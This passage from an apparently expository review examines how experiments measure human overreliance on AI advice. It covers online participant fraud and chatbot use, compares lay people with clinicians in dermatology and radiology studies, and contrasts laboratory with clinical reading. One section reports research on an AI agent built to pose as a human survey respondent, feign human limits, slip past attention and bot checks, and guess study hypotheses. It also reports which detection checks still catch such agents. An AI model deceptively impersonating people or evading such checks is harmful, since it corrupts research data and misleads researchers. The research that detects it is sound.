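Inattention can look like overreliance. In a yes-or-no task, a person who clicks at random will follow about half of the wrong recommendations, and a person who copies the AI to finish quickly will follow all of them. If one participant in ten copies every answer and the rest pay attention and follow 40% of wrong advice, the measured rate will be 46%. Random clicking also makes the groups in an experiment look more alike, so the study may miss a real difference between two designs.

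Removing these people is hard because someone who accepts every recommendation may be cheating, or may be showing exactly the behaviour the researcher wants to study. A doctor at the end of a long shift might also accept every recommendation. Attention checks should therefore test something other than whether the participant disagreed with the AI.

Some participants lie about who they are. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an industry of people who make money from surveys and share ways to get into them. Litman, a researcher interviewed for the article, found Facebook posts selling Mechanical Turk worker identities. He also found that many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English. A study that pays extra for clinicians gives such people a reason to claim a medical job. Researchers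 studying selective AI advice received suspicious responses from supposed clinicians.

False credentials matter less in a study of lay people, because participants need no qualifications. Stolen or duplicate accounts are still a problem, because one person's answers may be counted as coming from several people.

### Participants who ask a chatbot

Since late 2022, participants have also been able to have a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer the questions for them. To measure this, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded what 250 people typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use when someone copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted to using AI.

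Judging by these signs, 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk had used AI in the same five-minute survey. Each group had only about 50 people, so the Prolific figure represents four people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The difference between the platforms is still far too large to be due to chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or been the same person.

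Other figures for Prolific are much higher, largely because they measure something else. Zulkey (2024) reported that a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions, but this refers to their past behaviour, not to one particular survey. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. This figure is better read as an upper limit on AI use. Xu and Malkin found that 30.7% of their participants copied or pasted at least once, and most people do so for other reasons at some point.

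Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI. Their signs of AI use would miss anyone who photographed the screen and used the chatbot's answer for only one question, and could wrongly flag someone who drafted every answer in another program. Their survey also asked for written opinions, which give people more reason to use a chatbot than quick choices do.

### Fully automated respondents

An AI agent, a program that can operate a website by itself, could in principle complete a whole study. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one to test whether existing checks would stop it. The agent took on an invented age, education and income, remembered its earlier answers, and typed one key at a time with occasional mistakes. Westwood gave it 20 kinds of attention check 300 times each, and it failed only 10 of the 6,000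 trials.

The agent also got past most questions meant to detect AI. Researchers sometimes ask respondents to do something that is easy for an AI but hard for most people, such as writing code in an old programming language. Westwood had instructed the agent to imitate human limits, and it declined 97.7% of these requests.

For an experiment on overreliance, the agent's ability to guess the hypothesis is probably more worrying. When Westwood gave the agent a well-known study of public support for military strikes, it identified the purpose in about 85% of trials in one version and 96% in the other. An agent that recognises a test of overreliance could produce the overreliance the researcher expects.

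Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than maintaining an account on a platform. Prolific and similar companies track each account's identity, device and behaviour over many studies, and Westwood did not test whether his agent could open an account and keep it. They also complain that nobody can check his results because he withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their distinction is still sound. Westwood showed that an agent can pass the checks, but he did not show that many agents are taking part in studies.

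The best measurement so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 checks on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that most reliably separated the two. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. The rate was 6.0% on Prolific, between 8.6% and 19.6% on five other services, and 41.0% among Mechanical Turk workers recruited through the company CloudResearch.

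The Prolific rate did not differ significantly from the in-person rate. If honest people fail as often online as in a laboratory, and the checks catch every agent, the figures imply that about 4% of the Prolific respondents were agents. That may be too high, because people who looked up an answer or pasted in their own text could also fail. A study that Prolific funded, using Prolific's own detection tool, gave a lower estimate. The tool flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026).

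These findings make the choice of platform more important now. Buçinca and colleagues recruited from Mechanical Turk before chatbots were widely available, so their data cannot contain ChatGPT's answers. A researcher who repeated the study there today could hardly trust the result. Mechanical Turk announced that it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, which means many researchers can no longer use it.

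### Which checks still work

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, typing behaviour was the best single sign that a participant was an AI agent. They looked for unusually fast or regular typing, too few keystrokes, and suspicious pasting. Every agent running on its own from a general prompt failed this check, and nobody in the in-person group did. The other useful checks were a set of tasks too hard for most people, two instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read, and Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores how human a visitor's behaviour appears.

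Some familiar checks for bots were useless because AI agents passed them as easily as people did. Others were misleading because more than 16% of the people tested in person failed them. Without that in-person group, a researcher could have taken wrong answers to a hard question as evidence that many participants were bots.

Six AI agents built by outside experts who had not seen the survey each failed at least one of the five checks. A seventh, whose designer knew the checks and could practise on them, attempted four and was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes to finish a survey that people finished in about 8, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Such fraud doesn't pay at present, but it might if agents became cheaper. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their checks so that nobody can prepare for them.

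Preventing AI use is harder than detecting it. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they found no suspected cases, but the difference between none and four could easily be chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell but was still an estimated 27.5% or more, and 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Many of these people apparently did not intend to do the survey properly.

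Ordinary comprehension questions still have some value. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67.4% of suspected AI users answered one correctly, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. Chatbots can answer these questions easily, so the suspected users probably clicked through the multiple-choice items themselves. The difference also reflects where participants were recruited, because 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk.

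Response times are a weaker guide to whether a participant is a bot, but many experiments on AI advice record little except clicks and times. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that bots might have produced the odd timing patterns in one of their Prolific datasets. Chetverikov (2026) argued in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted that their markers were not enough to show that bots were responsible, though they still consider such studies vulnerable.

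A researcher can add an open question to a click-based experiment to get some typing to examine. But a participant could write her own answer and still show every X-ray to a chatbot. This would do particular damage in a study of AI advice, because some people in the group meant to work without AI would be using it. If people score 70% alone, and a fifth of them secretly use a chatbot that brings them to 90%, the group's average rises to 74%. An AI system that raises accuracy from 70% to 76% would then appear to add two percentage points instead of six, provided that nobody in the other group cheated. Setting the task in an invented world offers little protection, since a chatbot can probably read an alien's treatment plan as well as the participant can. Testing a small group in person on the same task would give researchers a baseline for judging how much outside help had changed the online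 results.

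## Do lay people and clinicians use AI advice in the same way?

A well-designed crowd study with honest participants can still mislead readers about doctors. Doctors know more about medical cases than lay people, which should help them notice when an AI is wrong but might also make them dismiss correct advice. The most direct way to compare the two groups is to give both of them AI advice, but most studies test only one.

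### A study of skin disease

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Each lay participant decided whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Half the photographs in the pool showed melanoma, and half showed dark skin. The researchers chose each person's 12 photographs so that the AI was right on exactly 10.

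The physicians had a harder task. They typed their three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 other photographs, ten of which showed one of four diseases: atopic dermatitis (a common form of eczema), pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin. The AI was right on about 79% of the physicians' cases. The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students.

Each participant received the AI's advice in one of four forms. Some saw only its prediction and how confident it was. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the explanations to justify predictions made by a separate classifier. Everyone answered twice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a human-first group, which saw the advice only after giving a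 first answer, or an AI-first group, which saw the advice first and gave its second answer after the advice had disappeared.

*Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 under a new title, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, described the study in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The main results in that account match those in the 2025 preprint, so peer review does not seem to have changed them. The more detailed figures come from the preprint.

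### What wrong advice did to each group

The AI's advice raised lay participants' accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, mainly by reducing how often they mistook harmless moles for cancer. Accuracy on moles rose by about 11 percentage points, which implies a gain of only about 1 point on melanomas, since the two were equally common.

The table shows how lay participants' accuracy changed with each form of advice, in percentage points.

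| Form of advice | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

People with written explanations gained the most when the AI was right and lost the most when it was wrong. They still did better overall because everyone saw five right predictions for every wrong one. Weighting the two columns by the AI's accuracy, as in the formula for team accuracy, suggests that written explanations would beat the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. However, the four forms did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. There is also only modest evidence (p = 0.035) that written explanations did more harm than the prediction alone when the AI was wrong.

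One of the misleading explanations concerned an unusual mole that the AI had classified as melanoma. Doctors look for melanoma by checking for asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours and a large diameter. GPT-4V described the two halves of the mole as not matching, which was reasonable, but unusual moles can also be asymmetrical. A lay participant who had just learned the signs of melanoma would probably find the explanation convincing.

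Lay participants also paid little attention to the quality of an explanation. Three dermatologists had rated all the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people who read a written explanation did about 12 points better than people who saw a heat map, apparently because the fluent text made them more willing to accept the AI's answer.

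The physicians' results looked very different. Without the AI, their first answer was right for 11.5% of cases, and one of their three answers was right for 16.1%. The AI raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points, to about 33% and 60%. When the AI was wrong, no form of advice changed their accuracy by more than about 2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

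The prediction alone helped physicians the most (25.8 points) and the written explanation helped them the least (17.7 points). This reverses the order among lay people, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance among so few physicians (p = 0.27). With written explanations, though, physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49) than it did without AI (0.08).

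According to Xu, quoted in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's explanation against her training, whereas a lay person uses the same explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the experiment supports it less than the figures suggest.

### How far could the physicians' accuracy fall?

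Wrong advice can lower people's accuracy only on cases they would otherwise get right. The lay participants were right about 70% of the time on their own, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy a lot. The physicians were right only 11.5% of the time on their own. If they were equally accurate on the cases the AI got wrong, wrong advice could have lowered their accuracy on those cases by at most 11.5 points, even if they had followed all of it.

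The physicians also saw few wrong predictions, two or three each and about 380 in total. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have had at most about 44 correct answers to lose, or 11 for each form of advice. Lay people with written explanations lost about 30% of their correct answers on the images the AI got wrong, assuming their initial accuracy on those images was also 70%. If physicians had lost the same share, they would have lost about three answers out of 11, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

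Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether physicians followed the AI. Suppose a physician thinks a rash is psoriasis, the AI predicts eczema, and the patient has Lyme disease. If she changes her answer to eczema, she has followed wrong advice, but her score stays at zero. This can't happen when a lay participant chooses between melanoma and a mole, because one of the two answers must be right, and anyone who switches to a wrong prediction gives up the correct answer.

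Physicians could give three answers, so a physician who was unsure about the AI's suggestion could list it second and keep her own diagnosis first. Lay participants had to accept or reject the AI's answer. Consistent with this, physicians' use of the AI was much more evident in their top three answers than in their first.

These objections mean that the experiment could have produced much the same contrast even if physicians were no better than lay people at recognising the AI's mistakes. They don't show that physicians follow wrong advice as readily as lay people do.

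### What the medical students add

Xu and colleagues recruited the students because, as they acknowledge, their two main experiments are not directly comparable. Students and physicians saw the same kinds of cases, typed their answers in the same format and received advice from the same AI. The students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Since both groups did the same task, its difficulty alone can't explain the difference.

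The researchers called participants "deferential" if they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13 points). People with less expertise in skin disease were also more likely to be deferential.

This measure counts some people as deferential who ignored the AI completely. A physician who is right on 11.5% of cases and never looks at the AI's advice has about a 74% chance of being wrong on all of the two or three cases that the AI gets wrong. For a student who also ignores the advice but is right on only 8% of cases, the chance is about 81%. This 7-point gap is as large as the one Xu and colleagues found, so a small difference in knowledge could have produced their result even if both groups treated the advice the same way. The researchers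 adjusted for age, experience, expertise in skin disease and personality, but their list of adjustments does not include each person's accuracy without the AI.

The same problem affects two other findings. Deferential lay participants had been less accurate on their own than the others (65.8% against 72.5%), and Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. This may be true, but people who know less will more often answer incorrectly in both cases the AI got wrong, whether or not they follow its advice.

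AI-first and human-first participants had about the same accuracy in the final round, among both lay people and physicians. But AI-first advice with a written explanation raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice. The 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so the difference amounts to about four physicians.

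The students are also not lay people. They know what eczema is and how a diagnosis works, and many had probably seen patients. They can show what some additional training and experience does, but not how someone with no training would have handled the physicians' cases. Lay people can't name a lymphoma of the skin from a photograph, but it would be fairly easy to have physicians do the lay participants' task of separating melanomas from moles. Both groups' accuracy without AI would then be well above zero, and following a wrong prediction could turn a correct answer into a wrong one for either group.

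### Clinicians who followed wrong advice

In other experiments, doctors' accuracy has had more room to fall. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays and short case descriptions. Each doctor received correct advice on six patients and incorrect advice on the other two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the doctors were told it came from an AI and half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

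Both groups were far less accurate when the advice was wrong. Among the radiologists, 28% correctly diagnosed both patients for whom the advice was wrong and another 28% misdiagnosed both, which implies an average accuracy of about 50%. Their accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher when the advice was correct. The other doctors correctly diagnosed about 38% of the patients for whom the advice was wrong, and 42% of these doctors misdiagnosed both. Their accuracy was about 38 points higher when the advice was correct.

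The researchers randomised which patients came with wrong advice, so the advice itself must have caused the gap. In the melanoma task, the gap between right and wrong advice was about 35 points for lay people who read written explanations and 23 for those who saw only the prediction. Wrong advice clearly affected the radiologists too, but the tasks are too different to rank the groups on these numbers, because right advice helps more when people have to name a disease than when they choose between two options.

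Gaube and colleagues had no group that worked without advice, so they couldn't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the benefit of right advice. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* describes a randomised vignette study that provides some of the missing evidence. Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI.

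The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but its supposed source made no significant difference to their accuracy. A survey of radiologists' trust in AI would therefore have been misleading about how much AI advice affected their diagnoses.

These doctors took part before language models were common in medicine and may have had little experience of AI advice. Doctors today might be more trusting because the systems are better, or more careful because they have seen them fail. However, the quality of AI systems in 2021 did not affect the results, because people wrote the advice. The AI-first design might also have led the doctors to look mainly for signs that supported the advice.

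Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested whether written explanations mislead people with medical training. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI that was right 70% of the time suggested a finding such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The suggestion came alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both, and every participant saw all four forms.

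The four forms gave similar accuracy overall. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with written explanations than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with the two combined. Written explanations did the most harm when they contained a lot of true information about the X-ray but supported a wrong conclusion. Participants were then about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation. They still liked written explanations best, and thought the AI was 17% less accurate with heat maps than with written explanations, although it was equally accurate with both.

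This is close to what Xu and colleagues found among lay people, and it counts against the idea that medical training removes the effect. The experiment was also better suited to detecting an effect than the skin study. Its 85 participants made about 510 decisions on wrong suggestions with each form of advice, compared with fewer than 100 for the physicians in the skin study, and they were right often enough for a drop in accuracy to show. But the participants included students, and the researchers chose people who knew enough to judge the AI but were likely to engage with its advice, so the results may not apply to experienced radiologists.

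### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

Written explanations can also help doctors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) is a vignette study of 101 American radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years of experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others received advice from the language model GPT-4 as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

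Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a single diagnosis and 9.7 points more accurate than those who received the list.

The step-by-step advice was also right more often. GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of the patients correctly when asked to reason step by step, 75% when asked for a single diagnosis, and 65% when asked for a list, counting only the first item. Some of the radiologists' improvement therefore came from better advice. Radiologists still did better with the step-by-step format after a statistical adjustment for this. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Radiologists in the control group already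 got 78% of those cases right, which left less room for improvement. It remains unclear how much of the benefit came from the explanation itself.

When both the AI's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer as the AI 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 31% with a single diagnosis and 80% with a list of five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other diseases. The figures include mistakes the radiologists would have made without the AI, and the AI's errors involved partly different patients in each format. Still, the 80% rate is hard to reconcile with the view that expertise reliably protects against bad advice.

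The results conflict with those from the skin study, where written explanations helped physicians least. One possible reason is how the explanations were written. In the radiology study, GPT-4 worked out its own diagnosis, so a gap in the reasoning could reveal a mistake. In the skin study, it had to justify another model's answer, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone. Radiologists are also better prepared to check reasoning about a scan than primary care physicians are to check it for a rare rash. Both studies used language models well behind the best available by 2026, and newer models may make fewer mistakes but justify them more convincingly.

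### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Doctors can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability that patients had various chest conditions. The radiologists saw an X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. In some versions of the experiment, they judged the same patient several times with different information, at least two weeks apart so that they would be less likely to remember their earlier answers.

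The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists' estimates did move towards the AI's predictions, becoming more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. The advice also improved their accuracy when they were unsure and reduced it when they were confident.

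The working paper first circulated in 2023, and its AI is an algorithm published in 2019. Radiologists may trust newer systems more, so the estimate of how much they underuse AI could be out of date. Agarwal and colleagues also found two reasons for the radiologists' errors that are likely to last longer. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent even though both came partly from the same X-ray.

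### How knowledge helps and gets in the way

A simplified version of the model that Agarwal and colleagues used shows how both errors can occur in the same person. A radiologist starts with her own odds that a patient is ill. The AI's verdict should change these odds according to its likelihood ratio, L, which is how many times more likely the AI is to give that verdict for an ill patient than for a healthy one. The exponent w is the weight she gives it:

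new odds = own odds × Lʷ

If the AI's evidence is independent of hers, w should be 1. Suppose she thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 0.25. The AI's answer is "pneumonia", as it is for 90% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't, so L is 9. Her odds should rise to 2.25, a probability of 69%. If she gives the AI's answer only half the correct weight (w = 0.5), they rise to 0.75, or 43%. She would then answer "healthy" and reject advice that was probably right.

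Now suppose that she and the AI have both noticed the same faint shadow, and it is the reason she put the chance as high as 20%. The AI's verdict then adds less, because her estimate already reflects part of its evidence. If, once she has taken the shadow into account, the verdict is only twice as likely for an ill patient as for a healthy one, her odds should rise to 0.5, a probability of 33%. If she treats the verdict as a fully independent opinion, she will reach 69% and call a patient ill who probably isn't. If she gives it half weight, she will reach 43%, which is still too high.

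Agarwal and colleagues show that if people's only error were giving AI advice too little weight, the advice would always improve diagnoses, though by less than it could. Advice makes diagnoses worse only when people also ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. They conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's evidence with their own properly, it is usually better to let either the radiologist or the AI decide a case alone.

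The model also shows how a doctor's knowledge can help correct the AI's mistakes. Someone who can't read an X-ray has no evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's answer, but a doctor can notice that the shadow is where two ribs overlap, or that the patient's history doesn't fit pneumonia. This evidence may be strong enough to outweigh the AI's answer. It is most useful when it comes from something the AI did not use, such as the clinical history in the radiologists' experiment.

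Knowledge helps in this way only if people can tell when their own evidence is stronger. Otherwise, they will reject good advice along with the bad. Judged by accuracy alone, both groups in the skin study relied on the AI too little. Lay participants were right on 76% of the images, but would have been right on 83% if they had copied every prediction. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the AI would have been right in about 68% of disagreements, so a typical participant with no special reason to doubt it should have accepted its prediction.

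The physicians made less use of the AI's help, at least in their first answers. The AI was right on about 80% of the cases, but the physicians got only a third right with its help. Assuming that wrong advice didn't change their accuracy, they put the correct disease first in only about 40% of the cases where the AI had named it, and included it in their top three in about 70%. Some of their apparent resistance to wrong advice may therefore be reluctance to follow any advice, because a physician who accepts few of the AI's suggestions will avoid most of its mistakes without recognising them.

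This doesn't mean that people should copy an AI whenever it is more accurate on average. A physician who examined the patient in person would have information that a photograph doesn't contain. Copying would have worked well in these experiments partly because the researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at about 80%, which participants couldn't be sure of in advance.

### Do experts benefit less from AI?

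Studies of doctors have mixed results on whether expertise changes how much AI helps. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies published between 2013 and 2025. Of those that compared how more and less expert clinicians performed, nine found that AI helped both groups by a similar amount, six found that it helped the less expert more, and two found that it helped the experts more.

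Less expert clinicians have more to gain, so AI may often help them more. Some of the nine studies that found similar benefits may have been too small to detect a difference. Counting studies can't settle this, because it gives a study of 30 doctors the same weight as one of 300.

The evidence on behaviour is just as divided. Five studies found that experts agreed with the AI less often than other clinicians did, and another five found no clear relationship between expertise and agreement. In two studies, experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. Similarly, 28% of radiologists in the 2021 X-ray experiment rejected both pieces of wrong advice, compared with 17% of the other doctors, although radiologists are also better at reading X-rays without advice.

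Researchers sometimes claim a difference between experts and others on too little evidence. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested advice that was always correct and sometimes came with marks on the image showing where the problem was. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 points among doctors in internal and emergency medicine (p = 0.04) and by 3.4 points among radiologists (p = 0.12). The title mentions only the first group, but the two effects differ by just 2.3 points, and a result that is significant in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ.

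Jackson and colleagues accepted only studies whose participants were health professionals with relevant clinical knowledge. Their "nonexperts" are therefore mostly trainees or doctors working outside their specialty, and only one of the 45 studies included medical students. A resident who has read a few hundred chest X-rays is much closer to a radiologist than to a crowd worker who has just learned where the lungs are. Even if all 17 studies had found the same benefit for experts and nonexperts, researchers would still have to test lay people and clinicians on the same cases to know whether lay people can stand in for clinicians.

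## What does clinical practice add that an online study leaves out?

Recruiting doctors instead of crowd workers brings a study closer to clinical practice, but in most studies the doctors still decide stored cases with no patient waiting. Researchers can test directly whether this matters in breast screening, because hospitals keep radiologists' original decisions and the same radiologists can be asked to read the same mammograms again outside the clinic.

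### The laboratory effect

*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared nine experienced radiologists' laboratory recommendations to recall women for more tests with the original clinical recommendations. Each radiologist read a mix of mammograms that she had already read in the clinic and others that none of the nine had read there. Both sets were "enriched" with a larger share of abnormal cases than ordinary screening has.

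On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = 0.035) and differed less from one another (p < 0.01). If this is generally true, a laboratory study of AI starts from an artificially low baseline, which leaves the AI more room to improve performance.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that the radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory, so removing the software may explain part of the laboratory effect. In their own experiment, they kept the information the same in both settings. Ten Australian experts each reread 200 mammograms they had reported in the previous five years.

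The researchers measured agreement between the two readings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). W was 0.72 when the experts reread the images in their own clinic and 0.73 when they did so in a laboratory. When five other experts read one set twice under identical conditions, W was 0.77, so the test readings matched the clinical ones almost as well as repeated readings matched each other. Without the women's earlier mammograms, agreement fell to 0.69.

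Soh and colleagues also found signs that sensitivity was higher in the test than in the clinic, the opposite of the laboratory effect, though the difference was not significant. Their choice of cases could explain it. They aimed to give each expert 10 cancers that she had caught and 10 that she had missed, which fixes her clinical sensitivity at 50%. An expert who missed a cancer through a momentary lapse will often catch it the second time, so her score would probably rise even if being in the laboratory had no effect.

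A test can also get average performance right but rank individuals badly. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) compared 83 American radiologists' results on sets of 109 mammograms with their records in practice. For difficult sets with 15 cancers, the correlation between sensitivity on the test and in practice was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.69). For sets with 30 cancers, it was close to zero.

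Chance explains some of this weak correlation. The radiologists in the main comparison had read an average of only 26 cancers each in practice, so at the average sensitivity of 87%, chance alone would shift a radiologist's measured sensitivity by about 7 percentage points. But a test set with 30 cancers measures sensitivity more precisely than one with 15, so it should have produced the stronger correlation, and it did not. Miglioretti and colleagues conclude that a test reflects practice better when cancers are few and hard to find, although the groups they compared were small.

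Where radiologists work probably has little effect on their performance. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 562 readings by 335 Australian radiologists, some at workshops and some at their own workplaces, and found no significant difference in performance. The radiologists were not randomly assigned to a location, but the result suggests that any difference between online studies and clinical practice is more likely to come from the cases and the consequences of the decisions.

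### How rare the disease is

Enriched sets change what an AI's alert means. Suppose an AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, and a proportion p of patients have the disease. The chance that an alert is right is:

0.9 × p / [0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p)]

The table applies this to 10,000 patients in an enriched study and in a setting where the disease is rare.

| | Half have the disease | 0.5% have the disease |
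|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 5,000 | 50 |
| Correct alerts | 4,500 | 45 |
| False alerts | 500 | 995 |
| Chance that an alert is right | 90% | 4.3% |
| Patients the AI misses | 500 | 5 |
| AI's overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The software is equally accurate in both columns, but a doctor would experience it very differently. In the enriched study, she can believe every alert and be right nine times out of ten. In practice, she would see about 22 false alerts for every correct one. If she learned to dismiss every alert, she would be right 96% of the time but would lose the AI's help with 45 of the 50 sick patients. An enriched study could therefore find that doctors trust alerts too much, even if a few months of false alarms in practice would lead the same doctors to trust them too little.

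The absence of an alert has the opposite effect. When the disease is rare, the AI misses it in one of every 2,000 patients examined, and a doctor who sees no alert can be more than 99.9% sure that the patient is healthy. Soh and colleagues' experts read a median of 6,000 examinations a year, so at this rate each would meet about three misses a year. In the enriched study, an expert would meet a miss in one of every 20 cases. Misses this frequent, like the frequent errors of a simulated AI, may keep her unusually watchful.

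A hospital can reduce false alerts by raising the AI's threshold, but the AI will then miss more disease. Researchers also can't easily reproduce the true frequency of disease in a study. If 0.5% of cases showed disease, nearly nine out of ten participants who judged 24 cases would never see a sick patient. Researchers can at least tell participants how common the disease is in the set, but Miglioretti and colleagues told their radiologists only that the sets contained extra cancers.

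### Information, fatigue and colleagues

In clinical practice, doctors also have to gather the information that a written case gives them. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested doctors on vignettes that supplied the patient's history, examination findings and laboratory results. They acknowledge that in practice doctors have to obtain these by asking questions, examining the patient and choosing tests.

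The information a doctor gathers also affects what the AI can consider. If she doesn't ask about a tick bite, an AI that reads only her notes can't take it into account, and both may miss Lyme disease for the same reason. In an online study, a vignette that mentions the bite gives the AI a chance to correct a participant who overlooks it.

Other studies leave out information that doctors normally have. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most earlier research found that seeing a woman's previous mammograms reduced radiologists' false alarms without changing how many cancers they detected. A reading study without those images could make an AI appear to prevent false alarms that radiologists would have avoided by using them.

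Short sessions don't show the effects of fatigue. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* describes research in which performance fell towards the end of long sessions, most clearly when radiologists read 100 chest CT scans with limited time for each. The effect did not appear in studies with 27 to 50 mammograms, and most of the crowd experiments are about that length or shorter. Doctors also have to stop for phone calls and urgent cases, and may then accept an AI's answer to save time.

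Colleagues can catch a mistake before it reaches the patient. Where two radiologists read each mammogram, the second may reject an error that the first accepted from the AI, so the same rate of overreliance does less harm. But each may check less carefully because she expects the other to catch mistakes. An experiment that tests people one at a time can't show which happens.

Doctors are also accountable for their decisions, both in court and through performance standards. Australian screening standards suggest recalling no more than 10% of women at a first screening and 5% at later ones. Soh and colleagues considered whether these limits had made their experts less willing to recall women in the clinic. If so, the experts should have raised more false alarms in the test, where no target applied, but their specificity was nearly the same in both settings.

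### Why one session may not predict the effect after months

Doctors in practice use the same AI for thousands of patients, and the way they use it may change. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) divides the AI's effect into parts. Suppose that, six months into a trial, doctors who have never had the AI make 70% of decisions correctly. Doctors using it for the first time that day get 76% right, those who have used it throughout get 72%, and those who used it until the day before get 66%.

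| Effect | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no use | 76 − 70 = +6 |
| Habituation | Continuous use against first use | 72 − 76 = −4 |
| Global | Continuous use against no use | 72 − 70 = +2 |
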